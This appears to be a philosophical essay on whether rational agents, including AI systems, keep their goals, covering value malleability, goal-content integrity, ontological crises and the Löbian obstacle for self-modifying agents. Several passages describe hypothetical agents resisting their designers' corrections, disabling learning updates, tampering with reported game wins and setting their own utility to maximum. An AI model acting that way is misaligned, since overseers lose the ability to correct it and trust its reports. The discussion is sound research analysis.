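In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values can change and that some changes are legitimate while others aren't. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, regardless of which values result.

Ammann illustrates the difference between legitimate and illegitimate value change with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and is obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann judges each case by how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is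 legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company built the system largely for profit, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann thinks AI systems are increasingly able to affect people's values, and that the designers of these systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

Her view conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, in which beliefs respond to evidence but preferences usually stay fixed. On that theory, most changes to an agent's preferences make its current preferences less likely to be satisfied, which is the basis of the argument that a rational agent would preserve its goals. In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Ammann replies that real agents keep meeting things they have no attitude towards yet, and that every change in their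 beliefs is also at least a slight change in their values.

Ammann's test can rule out changes that most people would welcome. She accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. The test is also a poor fit for changes that work only if the person can't turn back. Crossing a hanging bridge may be safe as long as nobody stops in the middle, and someone entering treatment for an addiction may want the staff to keep the door locked. We could make an exception for changes that a wiser version of the person would approve. She is wary of this, because there may be no single wiser version, and in practice we don't know what one would approve.

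Using the test, the Russian's wife can ask how her husband lost his ideals. If he spent years among the peasants and learned that the gift, as he had drafted it, would leave them in debt, he has found a mistake in his plan, and she has good reason to listen. But he may only have gotten used to being comfortable, which is what he asked her to guard against. Holton similarly holds that someone who gives up a resolution because he now thinks its premise was false isn't weak-willed, unless he came to think so only because of the desires he had resolved to resist. The older man may be unable to tell which happened, because he would judge it by his new values. His wife can at least compare the reasons he gives now with the ones he gave when he asked for her promise.

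## Would a rational agent preserve its goals?

The young Russian nobleman tried to protect his ideals from his older self. Many AI researchers expect that sufficiently capable AI systems would do much the same, whatever their goals. A machine that could rewrite its own program could change its goals as well as its speed, but these researchers argue that it would usually have good reason to keep its goals. Their argument assumes only that the machine plans ahead, not that it is proud of its goals or attached to them. If the argument works, it should therefore apply to people too.

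### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the aim of keeping one's goals "goal-content integrity". Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and the goal is about the future.
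2. The agent chooses whatever it expects to do most for the goals it has now.
3. How far the goal is achieved depends partly on what the agent does later.
4. The agent will usually do more for the goal later if it still has the goal then.
5. So keeping the goal usually does more for the goal than changing it would.
6. So the agent will usually choose to keep it.

In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would later destroy what it now wants to protect. Changing an agent's goals affects everything it does afterwards, so he expected such agents to examine themselves closely before changing anything.

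The argument covers only final goals. If Ruth wants her firm to survive, she should be ready to switch from cutting costs to borrowing as soon as borrowing would work better. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping a final goal could matter even more than survival. If a program's final goal is to make paperclips, deleting it doesn't set back that goal as long as an exact copy keeps making them.

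### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions, one of which concerns promises and threats. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips has 100 of them, and a thief can take 30. Punishing the thief would use up 40 more, leaving the agent with 30 instead of 70. The agent therefore won't punish the thief, and the thief knows this. If the agent gives itself a strong desire for revenge and lets the thief inspect its program, the thief stays away and the agent keeps all 100. Omohundro credited this exception to Carl Shulman. Bostrom added that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its agreements so that others would dare to make deals with it.

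This works only if the new goal is real, so the goal remains after the danger has passed. If a reckless thief steals anyway, the agent will take revenge and end up with 30 paperclips. It will also resist going back to its old goal, because it now wants revenge for its own sake.

An agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and covers situations that will almost certainly never occur. Other people may care what an agent wants, which can give it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. Some goals are about the agent's own goals, as when someone wants to become a person who is moved by compassion. Omohundro gave the stranger example of a machine whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. The machine does best by overwriting that function with one that is always zero.

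In each of these cases, the agent judges the change by the goals it has before making it. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that such an agent will usually keep its goals, and will change one only when its present goals favour the change.

### Three ways to value a changed future

Steps 2 and 4 depend on two unstated assumptions, that the agent judges the future by its present goals and that it foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically what happens when either assumption fails.

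In their model, an agent acts in steps. At each step it does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be its current one or any other in the model. They compared three kinds of agent.

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
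- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that a changed self would act differently.

Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips will make 100 of them if it keeps its goal. If it instead adopted a goal that counts paperclips and staples equally, it would make 5 paperclips and 100 staples, because staples are quicker to make.

| | Realistic agent | Ignorant agent | Hedonistic agent |
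|---|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of switching | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The realistic agent places no value on the 100 staples, so it keeps its goal. The hedonistic agent values the staples because it will want them by the time they exist, so it switches. The ignorant agent expects to make 100 paperclips either way, so it doesn't mind which goal it has and might switch by accident.

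The hedonistic agent could do better still by adopting a goal that gives top marks to everything. To see how much better, let u_t be the agent's utility function at step t, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and let h_t be everything that has happened up to and including step t. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A realistic agent tries to maximise the average it expects for

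u_t(h_t) + γ · u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² · u_t(h_{t+2}) + …

while a hedonistic agent tries to maximise the average it expects for

u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ · u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ² · u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …

The sums differ only in which utility function is used to score outcomes. If a hedonistic agent makes all its later utility functions return 1 for every outcome, its sum becomes 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that permanently sets its own utility to 1. If the program is hedonistic, it then has no further reason to play well.

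### Why the realistic agent resists

According to their main theorem, if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly by its original utility function, every later version of it will also choose perfectly by that function in every situation it actually reaches.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent replaces its way of choosing actions with one that would do worse, by the original standard, after some possible event. It could have taken the same outward action without changing itself, which would have given the same immediate result and a better one on average later. So the replacement wasn't its best choice, which contradicts the assumption that it always makes its best choice. The same reasoning applies to each later version of the agent.

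The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal way for an agent to behave involves no self-modification, which is true even of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers every optimal way for a realistic agent to behave, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do and never miscalculates, so the proof leaves aside errors that could build up over many self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what its values were defined to track. The theorem is most useful for showing which assumptions goal preservation depends on. An agent that lacks foresight, or that judges changes by its future goals, need not preserve its current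 ones.

Keeping a goal doesn't make it a good one. If the designers of the chess program wrote its utility function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to switch the learning off, because each update would make its later self worse at pursuing the current version. The theorem also allows the agent to tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this leaves the goal unchanged if the utility function counts only reported wins.

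The realistic agent may not be the only rational one. When Ruth considered having a child, she scored life without children at 70 and life as a parent at 40, but after becoming a parent she would have scored parenthood at 90. A realistic Ruth compares 70 with 40 and decides against having a child. A hedonistic Ruth compares 70 with 90 and has one, and few people would call her irrational. We'd be more worried if she took a drug that made her delighted with any life, although she would be following the same rule. We can use the theorem to work out what each kind of agent will do, but we need a separate argument about which way of valuing the future is rational.

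### The timing problem

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, even if it looks ahead. Their reason is that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

Suppose that on Monday an agent wants there to be 100 paperclips by Tuesday evening, so it prepares the wire. On Monday night it replaces this goal with one about staples, and on Tuesday it makes staples. Each day it worked towards the goal it had at the time, and according to Southan and colleagues, it didn't go wrong at any point.

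*Means-rationality* is taking suitable means to one's ends, and *ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as means-rationality. The agent might have given up paperclips for a bad reason, or for none, but that would be a failure of ends-rationality. Bostrom can't easily appeal to such failures, because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means, and holds that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal.

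Southan and colleagues argue only that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. They also accept that an agent can have other reasons to protect its goals. In a familiar thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He thinks murder is wrong, so he has a moral reason not to become someone who would commit it. We can't assume that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a similar reason to protect that goal.

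### Replies to the timing problem

Critics reply that the agent acted irrationally on Monday night. When it threw the goal away, it still wanted 100 paperclips by Tuesday evening and knew it wouldn't make them without the goal. If it had thrown away the wire instead, everyone would agree that it had acted irrationally, even though the paperclips weren't due until Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree about the wire, since an agent without it would fail on Tuesday at something it still wanted. But they think a goal is a special kind of means, because abandoning it can never make the agent fail at a goal it still has.

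That answer assumes that being irrational means failing at one's goals. But a careful driver who is late because a bridge has collapsed isn't irrational, while someone who bets her savings on a horse is, even if she wins. We judge the choice by what the person wanted and believed when she made it. By that standard, the agent's choice on Monday night looks as bad as throwing away the wire.

A related reply depends on what the goal is about. Derek Parfit noticed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Ruth may want to swim when the moon rises, but probably only if she still feels like it then. She loses nothing if the desire fades by dinner, so the timing problem applies to her. But the Russian nobleman wanted the peasants to have the land whatever he came to want later. His goal already gave him a reason not to lose it, because a change of heart could keep the land from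 them. The agent's goal is like his if it is simply that 100 paperclips exist by Tuesday evening.

Expected utility theory, which Omohundro relied on, treats the agent's goal in this second way. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Changing its own goal is just another action. In the earlier example, that action leads to 5 paperclips rather than 100, so an agent that values only paperclips would be making a mistake if it chose it.

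Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if instrumental rationality demands less than this. Many philosophers think it requires only a kind of consistency, in which someone who intends an end and believes a step is necessary for it must either intend the step or give up the end. Someone who wants to run a marathon but can't face the training can meet this requirement by giving up the marathon. On this reading, an agent that gives up its goal of making paperclips has done one of the two things rationality allows.

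Even if rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, it is hard to see why it would. The would-be runner gives up the marathon because she also wants to sleep late and spare her knees. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no other goal to give it a reason to change, and it can see that changing would mean 95 fewer paperclips. We can predict that it will probably keep its goal even if rationality doesn't require it to, just as we can predict that most people will eat lunch even though no law requires them to.

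The timing problem therefore seems to show that an agent can drop its goals without violating one weak requirement of consistency. If an agent chooses by expected utility and wants something unconditionally, the replies succeed, and we have almost as much reason as before to predict that it will usually keep its goal. The prediction is less secure for an agent whose goals work like Ruth's wish to swim.

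### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the prediction another way. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. He models her desires by assigning a random number to every possible way the world could go, then asks which choices those desires are more likely to favour.

Some desires give an agent reason to let its goals change. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one again. She could keep her goal by never pressing either button, but then she would never achieve it. Her best plan is to press the left button and let her goals alternate.

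If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two. With three or more options, if the random values she gives to outcomes follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is rarely extreme, and an option with a nearly certain outcome is more often the best or the worst. In Gallow's example with three options, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

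Gallow then considers choices made in sequence. Suppose Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between A and B. She knows that if she changes her desires, she will choose B.

If Sia cares only about whether she gets A or B, she never has a reason to change. If she prefers A, changing would make her lose it, and if she prefers B, she'll get it either way.

Sia may also care about whether her desires have changed, in which case "B with the old desires" and "B with the new ones" are different outcomes. Keeping her desires now lets her have the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to just one. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each has an equal chance of being the highest, so she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three. With ten options at the second stage instead of two, she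 prefers to keep them ten times out of eleven. She can rely on her future self to choose well among the options only if they both want the same things.

This tendency is real but limited. Gallow proves it for a simple decision and expects it to hold in many others, but doesn't claim that most decisions are of this kind. Real designers also don't pick desires at random. If Sia could bind herself to a plan as Ulysses did, she would have less need to keep her desires, because she would carry out the plan whatever she came to want.

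Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his ends, but he doesn't try to get it, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Protecting a goal can also require giving up too much. If the paperclip agent faces a 10% risk of someone switching its goal, and the switch would mean 95 fewer paperclips, the risk means 9.5 fewer on average. The agent should give up 9 paperclips to remove the risk, but not 20. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a similar difficulty for Bostrom's wider argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal before it can support any alarming conclusions.

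### Does a capable mind have one fixed goal?

All these arguments start from an agent that already has a definite goal. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist questioned this in the essay *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.) Many writers on AI picture such a system as a collection of abilities plus a single unchanging goal that determines when each one is used. Nostalgebraist pointed out that humans, the best example we have of general intelligence, don't seem to work like this. We think about our goals as well as how to achieve them, and sometimes we change our goals as a result.

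Ruth, for example, cares about her clients, her firm and her own peace and quiet, but has never decided exactly how much of one she would give up for another. Bostrom noticed that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggested that this might be because they don't know precisely what their values are. If nostalgebraist is right, the values themselves may be imprecise.

The argument can still work for a system with several goals. Omohundro considered a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers. A utility function can give each game a weight, and the machine would then protect those weights. The difficulty arises when the weights aren't fixed, so that how much of one goal the system would give up for another depends on its mood, its company or what it has just been thinking about. Such a system has nothing definite enough to count as the goal it is supposed to serve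 in step 2.

Omohundro thought that competition and self-improvement would remove this kind of looseness. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, it will pay to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, it ends up where it started with $300 less. Other agents can exploit preferences like these, so he expected a self-modifying agent to remove them. A theorem then implies that the agent will behave as if it were maximising some utility function.

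This is a reason to avoid circular preferences, but a weaker reason to have one permanent goal. People with somewhat inconsistent preferences rarely lose everything, because they notice when someone tries to sell them the same journey twice. They can fix that inconsistency without permanently deciding how much everything matters. And an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent today could still have different ones next year.

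An agent can act "as if" it maximises a utility function without having any reason to protect its goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least when an agent can't modify itself, any way of behaving is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever the agent was going to do anyway. A man who takes up a new religion every spring counts as maximising a function of this kind, but it gives him no reason to keep this year's religion. To predict that he will protect a goal, we need to know that he has lasting preferences about how the world turns out.

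Someone might still build an agent with a fixed goal, on purpose or by accident. A company that wants a long project finished has a reason to prefer a system whose goal won't change halfway through. A mind with many loose goals might also hold some more firmly than others, as Ruth does with her honesty. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument could then apply only to those firmer goals. Ruth might refuse a pill that would make her willing to cheat her clients, but happily take one that would make her like opera.

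## Can a goal stay the same when the agent's picture of the world changes?

An agent with good reason to keep its goal can still become unable to apply it after learning something new. Suppose engineers build a machine to turn as much matter as it can into diamond. The machine models the world as made of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Then the machine discovers that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but has no entry for carbon, so there is nothing for the utility function to count.

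A model's *ontology* is the set of things and states it contains. When an agent replaces its ontology but its goal still refers to the old one, it faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an *ontological crisis*. Nobody has altered the goal, and the agent may be determined to keep it, but the agent has to decide which new states count as the ones it wanted before it can make any plans.

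One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors receive, since the readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes that people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. For example, a machine whose goal was to receive pictures of diamonds could take over its own camera.

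### Translating the goal

De Blanc's alternative was to translate the goal into the new ontology. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. His method has three steps:

1. Take the old model and the new one, with the same possible actions and readings in both.
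2. Find a map φ that gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and a return map ψ from old states to new ones. Choose the pair that makes the two models' behaviour match as closely as possible.
3. Value each new state at the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

To measure the match, de Blanc asked how well each model could stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, use that model to predict what happens, and translate the result back. This prediction should agree with the new model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree too. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states after action x, and let A₀ and A₁ be their probabilities of each reading. The best maps are the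 ones that minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, the same measure of distance that Shenfeld and colleagues used. If the two models differ only in the names of their states, the best maps match each state to its counterpart and the sum is zero.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle square almost evenly between two old squares, but both of those were worth 0, so the new square was too. The right-hand end was still worth 1 and every other square 0, as most people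 would expect. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might aim for one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

### From two rooms to four

A split like this matters more when the old states have different values. Suppose a robot believes its house has two rooms, West and East. Moving east takes it to East and moving west takes it to West. Its light sensor always reads dark in West and bright in East. Its utility is 1 in East and 0 in West.

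It then learns that the house has four rooms. A hall and a kitchen lie side by side between the west room and the east room, and the sensor reads bright half the time in each. Moving east from either one leads to the east room, and moving west leads to the west room. When the robot leaves an end room, it is equally likely to enter the hall or the kitchen.

The maps that minimise de Blanc's sum match the west room to West and the east room to East with certainty, and split the hall and the kitchen equally between West and East. These two rooms resemble West exactly as much as they resemble East, so each gets a utility of ½. (The return map sends East to the east room with a probability of about 74%, and to each middle room with a probability of 13%. It can't leave the middle rooms out, because a move east sometimes ends in one of them, and the sum becomes infinite if a map rules out something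 that can happen.)

The table compares the result with two other ways of carrying the goal over.

| Room | De Blanc's method | "Be in the east room" | "Stay out of the west room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| West room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| East room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a two-room house, being in the east room is the same as staying out of the west room, so all three columns fit the old goal perfectly. The robot knows it is in the hall, but not how much being there is worth. Giving the hall a value of ½ would make sense if the robot were instead unsure which end of the house it was in.

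Usually the robot can ignore this question and go to the east room, which is best in every column. But suppose it is in the hall and has to choose between staying there and a gamble with a 70% chance of the east room and a 30% chance of the west room. It should gamble if the hall is worth 0 or ½, and stay if the hall is worth 1.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it takes too much computation for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the method as a preliminary attempt and says much work remains on when a model's answers still hold after its variables change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the problem is many problems of differing difficulty, including a group about how finely a model divides the world. The robot's problem belongs to that group and is probably one of the easier ones.

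### Finding the diamonds

Nate Soares and other AI researchers use the term *ontology identification* for the general task of linking an agent's goal to the right things in a model whose form nobody knows in advance. Common sense suggests that the diamond machine should decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep pursuing its goal. "Ontology identification", an article on the mathematics and AI website Arbital, calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a formula for it.

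A badly designed machine might never take this step. Suppose its engineers let it consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it receives the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer and ignore ours, even though its utility function hadn't changed.

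A machine that did rebind its goal would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward it. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The machine's old model contained only one kind of carbon, so its old goal doesn't settle whether to include carbon-14. The Arbital article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we describe minds by their parts. We may know all the facts about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much we care about the chimpanzee.

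The machine could ask its engineers, but it may not recognize them if its definition of an engineer also mentions indivisible carbon atoms. It might do better with a model that has several levels, just as an aircraft designer thinks about wings for some purposes and atoms for others. "Diamond" could then remain a concept at one level while the physics below it changed. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong puts all such cases on one scale, from a car with a new coat of paint, which is obviously still a car, to an extreme change of ontology, after which it may be unclear what to do.

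### Warmth and ghosts

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they would conclude that warmth is real and consists of moving particles, and they would go on valuing it rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth. Similarly, Ruth needn't stop caring whether her clients are happy when she learns that happiness depends on nerve cells.

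This is advice about what to value, and following it isn't logically required. According to Arbital, an agent that erased its love of warmth would be just as consistent as one that transferred it to moving particles. The rule is also harder to apply when one valued thing turns out to be two. If people had valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fire as a single thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

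The rule doesn't help at all when the valued thing doesn't exist. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Ruth puts flowers on her grandmother's grave to please her grandmother's ghost. She wants the ghost to actually be pleased, so an AI that only tricked her into believing it was would have failed her. But if there are no ghosts, nothing the AI could do would count as success.

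Wentworth thinks ordinary values raise the same problem. Most of them concern *latent variables*, things that people infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care how these things really are, even when they will never find out, but they define them within their own models of the world. An AI that plans with Ruth's model will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what she values. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

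Matching the models' behaviour, as de Blanc did, isn't enough. In Ruth's model, fresh flowers please the ghost and withered ones displease it. A model without ghosts has only states with fresh flowers and states with withered ones. If Ruth would see the same things under both models, they match perfectly, and de Blanc's method gives fresh flowers the value she gave to a pleased ghost. Ruth might accept this as a way to honour her grandmother, or she might feel she had been wasting her money, and the match is equally good in both cases.

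Many concepts do correspond to something in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and someone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern.

### Plus and quus

*Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses the puzzle of where an AI would get the extra information needed to learn, from a limited set of human answers, how a concept applies to every new case. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked much the same question about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

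Suppose Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. (A bookkeeper's real limit would be much higher, but there must be one.) She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she has to answer 5 to stay true to what she meant. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum she has done. The sceptic lets her remember her whole past perfectly and asks which fact about it shows that she meant plus. She can't settle this by citing an instruction she once learned, because she might have understood its words in a similarly odd way.

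The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's three objections to the reply that Ruth was always disposed to answer 125. First, Ruth's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she could take them in, so she isn't disposed to give their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call this a mistake, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly doing some other operation. Third, what Ruth meant determines what she *should* answer if she wants to be faithful to it, and her dispositions only determine what she would answer.

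The second objection also applies to goals. If a goal is only what an agent's choices tend to bring about, then whatever the diamond machine makes after its discovery will count as its goal. It could never be mistaken about its original goal, even if a bug in its translation led it to make glass.

### Replies to Kripke

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond any test we could run. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Ruth would give the right sum for huge numbers if she could keep repeating her usual procedure. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be near Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, while Ruth might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat the chess champion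 Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to do so now.

Jared Warren proposed that we work out what a person means by "plus" using only the answers she would give when sober, rested and clear-headed, provided that the share of mistakes among them approaches zero as she does more sums. This handles occasional slips well. But someone who meant quus and consistently got it wrong would give the same answers as someone who meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Warren can exclude this person only by including "she means plus" in his description of normal conditions, which would assume what he was trying to explain.

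Lewis thought that Ruth means plus because adding is more natural than quadding. Adding is doing the same thing with every pair of numbers, while quadding is doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Boghossian doubts that one idea of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Wentworth's example of the tree relies on a similar idea, and so does the hope that a good enough model of the world will already contain a category for diamond. Naturalness seems to be a good reason to reject "diamond until 2030 and glass after that" as a reading of the machine's goal. But it doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, because "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both natural categories.

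Other philosophers deny that we can explain meaning in more basic terms. Alexander Miller holds that a person's intention to add is simply a fact about her, and that training in a shared practice enables her to follow the rule. Kripke's own solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, does without such a fact. On this view, we say that Ruth means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and this helps us decide whom to trust with sums. Both views allow for mistakes, since a person can depart from a practice or from what the rest of us say. But they help less when an agent is the first to meet a new kind of case, because nobody has yet established a practice for it to follow.

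Suppose two copies of the diamond machine discover carbon-14 separately. One decides that it counts as carbon and the other that it doesn't. They now have different goals, so at most one of them can have exactly the goal they started with, but their shared past gives no reason to pick either. It seems more plausible that the original goal was incomplete, like the robot's goal before it knew about the hall, and that each machine has extended it. If a third copy took up making glass, though, we could say it had abandoned the goal, because even the old model gave glass no value.

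## Can an agent that rewrites itself keep its goals across many rewrites?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a rational agent would usually want to keep its goals, but whether it can do so depends on how well it judges each change to itself before making it. Rewrites, like the events in Whitehead's series, can pass on errors without correcting them. To have a 99% chance of keeping a goal through 1,000 rewrites, the agent's risk of losing it in each rewrite must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

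Ordinary testing is rarely that reliable, so researchers first turned to mathematical proof.

### Rewriting only with a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical design he called the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of its program acts in the world, while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, utility function and surroundings. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected utility than carrying on as before.

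If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search for other rewrites, so it must prove that making a change now is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concluded that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms. Like the realistic agent described earlier, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would reject a faster program that makes only staples.

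The machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove. And if its axioms describe its factory wrongly, even a valid proof can lead to a bad rewrite. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a less obvious limit, which arises when the new program will also act on proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to model "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

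Suppose a program runs a dam, and its goal is that the valley below never floods. It opens a sluice only if it has proved, in a proof system T, that doing so is safe. It now considers replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. It might reason like this:

1. The new program will open a sluice only if it finds a proof in T that opening it is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
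3. So whenever the new program opens a sluice, opening it is safe.

Step 2 is the difficulty, because the old program accepts only what it can prove in T. It would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves this claim, then the claim is true" only for claims it can already prove. The old program could therefore approve the new one only by proving for itself that every sluice the new one might open is safe.

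*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean Principle*: an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. If you could predict every move of a stronger chess player, you would already play as well as she does, so requiring exact predictions would defeat the purpose of building a better program.

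Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then opening sluice 7 is safe". Suppose T proves that its own reasoning about sluice 7 is sound, meaning that T proves "if T proves that opening sluice 7 is safe, then it is safe".

1. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had proved L, because it can check its own proofs. Together these would let T prove that opening sluice 7 is safe.
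2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves that opening sluice 7 is safe".
3. Because T trusts itself about sluice 7, it can go further and prove "if T proves L, then opening sluice 7 is safe".
4. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 1, T proves that opening sluice 7 is safe.

These steps don't depend on any fact about the sluice, so T would reach the same conclusion even if opening it would flood the valley. If T trusted itself about the claim that 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't trust itself about everything it might prove.

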